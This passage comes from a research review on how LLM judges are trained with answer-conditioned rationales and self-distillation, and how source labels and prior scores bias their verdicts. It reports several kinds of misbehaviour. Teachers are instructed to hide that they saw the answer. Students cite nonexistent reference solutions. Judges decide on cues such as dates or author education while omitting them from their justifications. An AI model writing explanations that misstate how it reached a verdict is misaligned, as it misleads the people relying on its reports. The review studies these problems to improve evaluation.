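Let μ be the average utility of blind texts. By the Bayes' rule formula given earlier, revealing the answer multiplies the probability of each text by s(z)/μ. The average utility of conditioned texts is then

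μ + Var(s)/μ

where Var(s) is the variance of utility among the blind texts. Variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall. If half of the blind texts lead to the right answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

The algebra is correct, but it does not contradict Lee and colleagues, because utility measures how certain a text makes the answer. A text that opens with "the answer is 408" makes 408 almost certain, so its utility is close to 1 even if no reasoning follows. The kind of line that caused most of the harm in the experiment with 935 problems therefore gets a near-maximum score. The proof also assumes that a model's blind and conditioned writing obey Bayes' rule, which may not hold for real models.

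Lin and colleagues train one model to reason both with and without the answer, and they penalise differences between the two kinds of writing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9%, against 35.4% for the best alternative trained by reinforcement learning without seeing answers. When they dropped the part of the training in which the model reasons from the question alone, results got worse, especially in maths. Zhou and colleagues also combined the explanations with reinforcement learning on attempts made without seeing the answer. Both successful methods therefore kept making the model practise without the answer, which the students in Lee and colleagues' experiment never had to do.

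### Does this carry over to judges?

Lee and colleagues found no penalty on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the conditioned student scored 40.2% and the blind student 37.6%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the conditioned student scored 54.0% and the blind student 54.8%. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

That would be reassuring about judges, which often choose between options too, but the tests don't establish that it is safe to train them on conditioned text. Both students had learned only from maths solutions, and the damage from conditioned maths did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The tests didn't cover a student that learns from conditioned text about choices, which is how developers train judges.

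The tests may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a loss. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in Lee and colleagues' set-up and 58.1% in Peng and colleagues', so it may not have been reasoning at full strength in Lee and colleagues' tests. Peng and colleagues saw the score fall to 49.5% after training on reasoning written with the reply in view. However, they had no student trained on reasoning written without the reply to compare on that test, and their training data contained little science or maths, so some of the fall may come from the change of subject.

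Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained students on multiple-choice questions in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. The teacher was a large DeepSeek model, the three students had 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each question had up to ten options. Students did worse when the teacher had been given an answer to explain for every question than when it had reasoned unaided. Choosing among options therefore doesn't protect a student if its training text was written to explain a given answer.

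Goncharov and colleagues also tried a milder use of the answer. The teacher attempted every question blind, and only after a wrong attempt did it see the correct option and continue its own reasoning to reach it. Students trained on this reasoning averaged 52.5% accuracy, against 51.6% for those trained on unaided reasoning with the mistakes left in. With a shorter limit on the students' reasoning, the averages were 52.7% and 52.8%. These are single runs, so the safest reading is that correcting failures neither helped nor hurt. RM-R1 used the answer in much the same way when o3 rewrote Claude's mistaken judgments. Con-J's hinted prompts, which named the better answer and asked for the rationale, are closer to the request that lowered scores by 16.2 points.

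Two studies compare ways of writing justifications for tasks closer to judging. In *JPO* (2026), a student model learns to predict the outcome of criminal cases from explanations by a teacher model that has seen the real judgment. Without constraints, the teacher started from the judgment and argued backwards. When a prompt made it reason forward from the facts, the student predicted sentences better. When lawyers changed one decisive fact in a case, such as the quantity of drugs, the forward-trained student's prediction also moved in the legally expected direction markedly more often. This agrees with the derive-first result, in a task that ends in a verdict. However, the teacher saw the judgment in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how a teacher that hadn't seen it would have done.

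*RexDrug* (2026) compares blind and label-conditioned reasoning as training text for a system that reads medical text and classifies how drugs are used together. On 658 examples for which both methods had produced acceptable reasoning, students trained on the two kinds of text performed about equally. The blind student scored higher on three of four measures and lower on the fourth, with no difference larger than 1.3 points. However, the prompts for the label-conditioned text demanded forward reasoning, and a second model screened every text. Of the 264 examples that failed this review, 223 failed because the reasoning cited the label or worked backwards from it. The comparison therefore suggests that label-conditioned text can be harmless once the obvious rationalisations have been removed.

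*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that explanations written with and without the label hardly differ. Four teacher models explained how persuasive an image was under both conditions, and automatic measures put the similarity in meaning at about 92%. However, the comparison covers only cases where the teacher found the right label unaided, which are the cases with the least need to rationalise. Similarity scores are also a poor guide to harm. The line that Lee and colleagues deleted was 1.4% of the text, so two solutions that differ only by that line would look nearly identical.

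The answer-first rate must be measured and interpreted carefully for judges. A comparison of answers A and B mentions both letters throughout, so a program would have to look for the first statement of preference, not just the first mention of the winner. Models also often give an early verdict when nobody has supplied one. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a model checked whether written reasoning about moral questions had taken a side within the first third. It had in 62.8% of cases when the prompt asked for the verdict first, and the rate varied more between models than between prompts. Judges can also reverse an early verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that some judges open with one letter and reason their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

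Justifications written without seeing the label may be easier to obtain for verdicts than for hard maths. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), sampling without the label produced an acceptable justification for 96.5% of 7,191 examples, with about ten attempts per example. Some of these justifications will have matched the label by luck.

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and the position of the answer. Like DeepSeek-GRM's scores, neither measure shows whether a judge's explanations are honest. *JPO* comes closer to testing faithfulness by changing one fact and checking whether the verdict changes, because a model that ignores the facts it cites should give the same verdict.

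Goncharov and colleagues told their teacher model to write as if it were solving the question from scratch, with natural uncertainty, and never to hint that it had the answer. Lin and colleagues gave similar instructions. Such text may train a more accurate student than an open rationalisation would, but it misrepresents how the writer reached the answer, and a judge trained on it learns to imitate a search for the answer that never took place.

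## Why can a student not fully learn reasoning that depended on a hidden label?

A teacher that sees the label can write things that its student cannot work out without it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, trace the theory behind this problem to 2009, when Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning using privileged information. For example, a program learning to read X-rays might train on images paired with biopsy results, although doctors will later give it only the images. The hope is that the extra information makes learning easier without the program coming to depend on it.

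For language models, researchers in 2026 have studied this mostly through on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with a worked solution added to its prompt. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means the student writes the text used in training, whereas in RM-R1 the teacher wrote it.

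The method needs little generated text. Robert and Qader report that it matched a common form of reinforcement learning in maths with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. They count more than 200 works in the field by August 2026.

### The best student is an average

Let s be everything the student can see at some point, meaning the material and the text so far. The teacher also sees the label y, which for a problem solver is the answer or worked solution. The teacher gives the next token a the probability q(a | s, y), and the student gives it p(a | s). The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

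KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_a q(a | s, y) log [q(a | s, y) / p(a | s)]

It is zero if the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. The student has only one set of probabilities for s, whatever the label is, so its expected loss is an average over the labels that could accompany s:

L = Σ_y P(y | s) KL(q(· | s, y) ‖ p(· | s))

Now let q̄ be the teacher's average behaviour over those labels:

q̄(a | s) = Σ_y P(y | s) q(a | s, y)

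Since log(q/p) = log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/p), the loss splits into two parts:

L = Σ_y P(y | s) KL(q(· | s, y) ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Only the second part depends on the student, and it is zero exactly when p = q̄, so the best possible student reproduces the teacher's average. The first part remains no matter how long the student trains. It equals the mutual information between the label and the next token given s, which measures how much knowing the label would help predict the teacher's next token.

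Three papers prove versions of this result: *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026), and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026).

The leftover loss disappears if s determines the label and the student can work it out from s. For example, a student that can multiply 17 by 24 doesn't need to be told the product. Hossain and colleagues point out that each problem in their training set has a single reference solution, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer something about the solution from the problem. A weaker student can also lower its training loss by memorising which solution belongs to which problem, but that won't help it with new problems.

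### A claim with nothing behind it

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B, and the material it can see leaves the labels "A" and "B" equally likely. Its teacher sees the label. The teacher writes "A contains an error" with probability 0.9 if the label is "B" and 0.1 if the label is "A". Treating the sentence as a single token, the best student writes it with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

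The leftover loss is the same under either label:

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Any other student does worse. For example, a student that wrote the sentence 90% of the time would match the teacher perfectly when the label was "B", but its average loss would be about 1.27 bits.

The student mixes the teacher's sentences but keeps their certainty. The teacher knew the label in every training example, so it had little reason to write "I can't tell whether A is correct", and a student that learns from its text will rarely write that either. Instead, in half of the cases where it can't tell, the student states flatly that A contains an error. The label is "B" nine times out of ten when the teacher writes this, but only five times out of ten when the student writes the same words, because the student saw nothing that indicates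 whether A is correct.

A student that learns by imitating finished teacher text also learns to treat its own random choices as evidence. In that text, 90% of the justifications containing "A contains an error" belong to the label "B". After writing that sentence by chance, the student therefore continues as if the label were "B", perhaps by naming the error and then choosing B. On-policy training avoids this particular mistake because the student writes the training text itself, without seeing the label, so "A" and "B" remain equally likely after the sentence. In half the cases, the teacher's probabilities then push the student to retract it.

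Developers often run judges so that they always choose the most probable continuation, so a judge that only slightly favors a sentence can end up always writing it. For example, if the visible material made "B" 60% likely, the best student would give the sentence a probability of 0.58, but a judge run this way would write it every time.

### What survives the averaging

The student can still learn whatever the teacher would write under every label, because averaging over the labels preserves it. If the teacher always multiplies 17 by 24 before commenting on either answer, the student can learn to multiply first. This may partly explain why instructions that did not ask for reasoning towards the answer did so little harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that changes that depend on the hidden information may cancel out, but if they raise the student's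 chance of success on average, the student keeps that improvement.

A teacher that always succeeds can provably teach a student nothing. In one example, the task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same. The student picks each digit at random and succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and copies its last digit into all ten places, so it always succeeds. But that last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so on average the teacher writes each digit half the time at every position. The student already does the same, so it learns nothing from the teacher.

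The Bayes' rule formula given earlier leads to a similar cancellation. If one consistent probability model produced both the blind and the label-conditioned texts, averaging the label-conditioned texts over the model's own beliefs about the label would exactly reproduce the distribution of blind texts. Training could then help only by correcting those beliefs. But real models can violate Bayes' rule, for example by writing about a hidden solution.

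Remarks that cite a reference solution remain common when the teacher's outputs are averaged over possible solutions, because the teacher can write "the reference solution says" whichever solution it has. Yang and colleagues observed such remarks in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. After self-distillation, it answered a statistics question with "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", although its prompt contained no reference solution. These remarks became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

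Yang and colleagues attribute both trends to the leftover loss. It has no effect on the student when averaged over all possible solutions, but they argue that each training example pushes the student towards its own solution and that these effects need not cancel in practice. This could explain why a student memorises solutions. The phrase "the reference solution" has a simpler explanation, because it doesn't depend on which solution the teacher saw and so is part of the average.

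Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that students wrote "the given solution" when answering test questions that came without one. To see what the teacher was steering students towards, the researchers let it continue a student's attempt for up to 16 tokens at points where the two disagreed strongly. The teacher's extra information in this test was an outline of the solution as a graph. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the extra information and 64 recognisable attempts at correction.

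### Teachers that solve more

The extra information does help the teacher. In a separate test by Du and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems in at least one of eight attempts. With the full solution in its prompt it solved 95.9%, and with only a plan of the solution 99.4%. But the students trained by these two teachers both scored 56% on AIME 2025, compared with 66% for the baseline. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop is about three problems.

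Hossain and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's advantage came from knowing the answer. They took the student's attempts, cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and had the model continue with different material in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer when the original attempt had failed.

| Extra material in the prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
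|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 77 | 67 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 |
| Worked solution without the answer | 51 | 50 |
| None | 37 | 50 |
| Solution to another problem | 32 | 37 |

The answer alone accounted for more than half of the teacher's advantage for the smaller model, and a solution with its answer removed did not help the larger one. These results cover only the 69 and 72 problems where the answer did not appear elsewhere in the solution. When the original attempt had succeeded, the smaller model reached the correct answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. The teacher's advantage over the student is therefore largest on failed attempts, which made up about 70% of those used in training.

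A teacher may also reach a correct answer with little reasoning of its own. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, selected maths problems that Qwen3 models had failed in all 12 attempts. The three model sizes solved between 40.5% and 64.2% of these problems with the worked solution in the prompt, and at most 2.9% without it. In a blind check of the confirmed improvements, 45.7% were self-contained derivations and 33.3% closely copied the supplied solution. These rates depend on the problems, since on a second dataset 87.5% were self-contained and 10.0% were close copies.

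Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether a teacher with the solution could recognise a mistake, which is closer to what a judge does. They took 200 attempts per model size and cut each one off at two points, before and after its first error. The teacher had to say whether each piece was correct so far. With the solution in view, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the pieces that contained an error. It judged both pieces correctly in at most 13.0% of pairs, which was not reliably better than without the solution.

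In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher gives probabilities rather than explicit verdicts. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked where the student's reasoning first went wrong and checked whether the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities more there than at sound sentences. They found little difference between the two. The average change over a whole attempt also did not reliably separate correct attempts from wrong ones.

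The same models did somewhat better when they had to write a critique. Given a failed attempt and the reference, Qwen3-1.7B quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in about 20% of cases, and the stronger GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires a search, which a model can carry out while writing but not while assigning probabilities to someone else's text. Their argument favours judges that write before they decide. However, the models were told that every attempt had failed, and Qwen3-1.7B still missed most of the errors.

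### Gains that don't come from the solution

Some students improve after self-distillation. To test whether they learned from the hidden solution, several audits took it away from the teacher. The teacher still differed from the student because it had thinking mode on, a setting in many recent models, including Qwen3, that makes them reason at length before answering. The student wrote its attempts with this mode off.

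With thinking off, Qiu and Agarwal's students scored higher when their teacher had seen only the problem than when it had seen the solution. The leads were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes, although the 1.4-point lead could be chance. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, likewise found that showing the teacher the solution had little effect. Their three Qwen3 models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after learning from a teacher with the solution, and 55.4% after learning from one without it.

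In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) prepared six versions of the hidden material for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no hidden material, 1.7 points when the teacher had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 points with a polished solution. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution were no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. At an early checkpoint, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2.0 points more with the full record than with no hidden material, so hidden material may help a little.

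Such gains are harder to interpret because many implementations cap how much each possible token can add to the loss. A token that has reached the cap no longer pulls the student towards the teacher. The averaging result describes training without this cap. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the cap, keeping thinking off throughout. Without the cap, students moved closer to the teacher, wrote less and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% on AIME 2024. With a very low cap, Qwen3-8B rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, but moved away from its teacher and wrote more than twice as much.

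He and colleagues then pushed students away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 71.5% even when the teacher had a solution to an unrelated problem, so the improvement can't have come from knowledge in the solution. They conclude that moving away from an informed teacher makes a student reason for longer, which raises its score.

The size of the harm also varies between studies. In *CEPO* (2026), students trained by self-distillation fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. Yang and colleagues' student declined during training but still finished with an average of 52.5%, slightly above its untrained model's 51.5%.

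### Information that transfers

Privileged information has worked better for agents, which complete tasks by taking actions such as looking up a customer's order. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a record of a stronger model's actions without the reasoning behind them. They trained the teacher and student together and penalised the teacher when its behaviour differed too much from the student's. On customer service and travel planning tasks, their students outperformed models trained with the standard method, which is fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

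*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of hidden material on three sets of agent tasks. Records of successful runs generally taught students more than short hints did. Among the hints, those that analysed mistakes and described reusable strategies usually did better than plain summaries. But adding the stronger model's reasoning to the record lowered the scores of a student that already reasoned at length.

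The averaging result suggests that these records transfer because they describe procedures that an agent can reuse. "Find the customer's ID, then fetch the order" applies to many customers, and the agent can discover the ID by following the procedure, whereas a bare answer to a maths problem applies only to that problem.

Zou and colleagues also found that a teacher's success does not reliably predict how much its student will learn. On one set of tasks, the hidden material that helped the teacher most also tended to help the students most, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.96. On simulated household tasks, the correlation for one student was −0.56, so material that helped the teacher more tended to help that student less. In these tasks, the teacher could copy the last action from the record without carrying out the steps that led to it.

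### From solvers to judges

All of these studies trained models to solve problems or complete tasks, so applying their results to judges is an inference. But the averaging result holds for any text and any label, including a judge's justification and the verdict it must support. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a student that imitates whole justifications has at most one bit of leftover loss per example. That is tiny for a justification of hundreds of tokens, but it may fall on the sentence that gives the reason for the verdict.

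The loss is largest where the visible material does not determine the label. Developers tend to reveal labels in these cases, as RM-R1 and RationalRewards did. If a preference was a matter of taste or the label was a mistake, even a perfect student could not infer the label from the material. It could only learn to write the kinds of reasons that tend to accompany each verdict.

In Qiu and Agarwal's error test, the teacher missed most errors even though it had a complete worked solution. A model that writes training text for a judge often has only the verdict, so it has less to check the answers against and may name a flaw in the losing answer that does not exist.

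## Do labels shown during judging change the verdict and the explanation?

Judges can also see labels and cues while judging, because evaluation systems often give them more than the texts, such as the name of the system that wrote an answer or the score an earlier judge gave it. Researchers test the effect of this extra information by keeping the texts fixed, changing only the information, and comparing the verdicts and explanations.

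### Two summaries under five conditions

Tapwal and colleagues tested this in May 2026, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its choice in two to four sentences. It judged 1,000 pairs in each condition. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither was much better than the other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

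The cue was a source name beside each summary, either "LLM" or "TradML", which stands for older machine-learning programs that summarise a text by extracting sentences from it. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge sees no source names.
- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the name "LLM" and summary 2 the name "TradML".
- **Flip:** the two names change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that look credible but contain no information.
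- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with the flipped names, then sees the true ones and decides again.

The "true labels" in Tapwal and colleagues' truth condition are source names, which identify the kind of system that wrote each summary but not which summary is better. For the paraphrased pairs, the name "TradML" was also wrong, because a language model had written that summary too. The study therefore tests whether judges follow source names, not what they do when they see the correct verdict.

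### How the verdicts moved

Tapwal and colleagues distinguish outcome anchoring, where a cue shifts the verdicts, from rationale anchoring, where it shifts the explanations. To score outcome anchoring, let p(o) be the share of verdicts with outcome o, which is a win for summary 1, a win for summary 2 or a tie. The rise in an outcome is

rise(o) = max(0, p(o) with the cue − p(o) when blind)

and the score is

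outcome anchoring = rise(favoured) / [rise(favoured) + rise(opposite) + rise(tie) + ε]

The favoured outcome is a win for the summary labelled "LLM", which is summary 1 under truth and summary 2 under flip. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Judges that gave a verdict directly scored 1.00 with true names and about 0 with flipped names, for all five models. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each of these judges chose summary 1. None ever declared a tie. The counts suggest it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that true names controlled the verdicts and false ones had no effect.

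| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Both true and flipped names pushed every judge towards summary 1. The formula counts this shift as following the name when the names are true, which gives 1.00, and as going against it when they are flipped, which gives 0. Swapping the names changed how often Gemma chose summary 1 by 20 percentage points and Llama by 10, and left the other three judges' totals unchanged. Adding flipped names where there had been none raised choices of summary 1 by 26 to 49 points. Most of the effect therefore came from showing names at all, whether true or flipped. Mistral and Zephyr may still have preferred one name to the other, but the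 totals could not show this because both judges chose summary 1 every time.

The score is also a share of the movement, so it does not depend on the movement's size. When Llama had to write down its evidence before judging, true names raised its choices of summary 1 from 37 to 42 in 1,000, while ties and choices of summary 2 fell slightly. The formula gives 1.00 for those counts, as it does for the rise from 470 to 860 in the table. But the paper reports no score above 0.77 for that procedure, which doesn't fit its counts. Another breakdown in the paper shows the direct judges moving towards summary 2 under flipped names, which also contradicts them.

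A prompt that told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency helped only when the names were hidden, in which case judges declared ties on 71% to 84% of pairs. When the names were shown, ties fell to between 7% and 22%, and judges mostly chose summary 1 whether the names were true or flipped. But when the two summaries were identical, judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite the different names. Names may affect the verdict only when a judge can find some reason in the texts, however small, to prefer one over the other.

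### How the explanations moved

For rationale anchoring, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at pairs where the judge reached the same verdict with flipped names as it had when blind. A program turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for unrelated, to −1 for opposite directions. Their measure of drift is

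drift = average of [1 − cos(explanation with flipped names, blind explanation)] / 2

The paper reports drift of 0.75 to 0.81 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations, but as reported, these figures are weak evidence that the names changed the explanations. A drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.50, and 0.81 means −0.62. Such strongly negative similarities are surprising, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would normally share much of their content. In the paper's tests of writing style, drift was only 0.08 to 0.28, which corresponds to similarities of 0.84 to 0.44. Perhaps the higher figures measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

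Another measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured name, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other name, and 0.5 if neither is closer. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43, and Llama scored between 0.25 and 0.35. Tapwal and colleagues call Mistral's result the strongest alignment with the names, but an average below 0.5 means that more explanations were closer to the other description. Blind explanations might score the same, so the figure can't show that the names had any effect. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

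### Writing the evidence down first

The most promising result concerns a procedure that Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, or evidence locking. It has four steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passage that supports each note. It may not give scores or a verdict yet.
2. The notes become final, and the judge may not edit them.
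3. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. It combines the scores with equal weights, gives a verdict, and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Locking the evidence helped most in the reveal-after condition. After the true names replaced the flipped ones, direct judges changed their verdict on 76% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model. Judges with the list of criteria changed theirs on 76% to 82%, and judges with locked evidence on only 5% to 22%.

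The direct judges may not have been following the corrected names. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, whether the names were flipped or true, yet they changed their verdicts on 76% and 82% of pairs, respectively, after the true names were revealed. The true names can't explain these changes, since on their own they led to the same choices as the flipped names. Being told of a correction may be enough to make these models change their answer. Asking them again with the same names would have tested this.

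Locking also makes a stable verdict more likely because the judge can't rewrite its notes after the reveal. Locked judges called about 82% to 94% of pairs ties in every condition. That was sensible for near-identical paraphrases, and the human checkers agreed, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie will look resistant to any cue. In other comparisons, judges preferred a language model's summary to an extracted one at least 97% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues don't report those results separately for locked judging, so a locked judge might miss real differences in quality.

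The source names stay in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so a name could still influence which passages it quotes. There is little sign of this in the verdict counts, and locked judges were less susceptible to differences in writing style. But the procedure only fixes the order in which the judge writes its notes and scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the notes determined the scores.

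### True names against false ones

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of naming an author from the effect of whether the name was correct. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because every selection came from the same list of ready-made sentences, a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style.

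Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had scored almost equally when blind to the source. The judge then scored each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as "another language model". Selections described as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when that was true and 4.91 when it was false. When described as another model's, the judge's own selections averaged 4.50 and the others 4.48. The description shifted scores by 0.43 points, and the real source had no detectable effect.

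Six of the ten judges gave work higher scores than they had given it blind when it was described as their own, and lower scores when it was described as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a follow-up with research proposals, describing a proposal as the judge's own work raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

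Source names don't always have this effect. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trusted the same text more when it was labeled as human-written. But *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of news comments, and found no reliable difference in ratings between any two source labels. The labels influenced the study's 505 human participants much more. They rated comments with faulty logic 3.35 out of 5 when told that a human had written them, and 2.40 when told nothing. The models may have done better here than in Chae and colleagues' experiment because a judge can find a logical error in the comment itself, whereas the originality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of taste.

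### Influences that justifications leave out

A verdict that depends on a cue is less of a problem if the justification mentions the cue, because a reader can then discount it. In *The Silent Judge*, which contains the experiment with invented dates described earlier, Marioriyad and colleagues measured both the influence and the mention. They define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when two cues change places, but they calculate it as

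verdict shift = P(first answer wins | cues a, b) − P(first answer wins | cues b, a)

Here "cues a, b" means that the first answer carries cue a and the second carries cue b. The acknowledgement rate is

acknowledgement rate = justifications that mention the cue as a reason / all justifications

For example, GPT-4o chose the first of two short stories 78% of the time when that story was labelled "human" and the other "LLM", and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift is 16 points, but this is a net figure, so it can understate the number of flips. If 20 verdicts in 100 moved towards the human label and 4 moved away from it, 24 would have flipped, but the shift would still be 16. The same calculation for Tapwal and colleagues' direct judges gives 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and 0 for the other three.

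GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally preferred answers labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and "LLM" to "unknown". In judging explanations of everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped. Several other shifts were only 3 to 7 points on 100 pairs, which could easily be chance. None of either model's justifications acknowledged any of the cues.

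Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six AI judges, all now old models, and to the supposed author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives their results for creative writing. A positive shift means the judge favoured the story dated 2025 over the one dated 1950, or the story by an "educated" author over the one by an "uneducated" author.

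| Judge | Shift from date (points) | Mentions date (%) | Shift from education (points) | Mentions education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

At least 74 of Qwen's 100 verdicts depended on the author's education, but only 13% of its justifications mentioned education, so most of the justifications for those verdicts left out a deciding factor. Age also shifted verdicts, but none of the judges' justifications for the stories mentioned it. Gender had little consistent effect.

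Despite the paper's title, some judges did mention the cues in their justifications. On everyday factual questions, Gemma mentioned education in 58% of its justifications and Qwen in 76%. Gemma mentioned dates in 46% and Qwen in 57%, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

A mention of the cue also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. Gemma and Qwen referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their justifications for factual answers, although the shifts were 0 and −3 points. The acknowledgement rate covers all verdicts, including those that would have been the same without the cue, so a fully faithful judge whose verdict depended on the date in 30 of 100 cases would need to mention it only in those 30. A rate of zero alongside a large shift is clear evidence of omission, but intermediate rates are hard to interpret without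 checking which verdicts changed.

The prompts may have encouraged the omissions. For factual questions, judges had to choose the better response, "considering correctness and clarity", and give only a brief reason. A date may be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. But a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have mentioned it in its justification.

### Earlier scores and verdicts

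A score from an earlier judge is closer to a label than a source name is, because it expresses a verdict on the same text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such scores change later ones. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was enough for acceptance. Some prompts also included a note with an attempt number, a statement that the text was a revision, and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, but the judges did not know that.

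The note lowered average scores for seven of the eight judges by a statistically reliable amount:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 |
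| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

Even a fraction of a point can matter near the threshold. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

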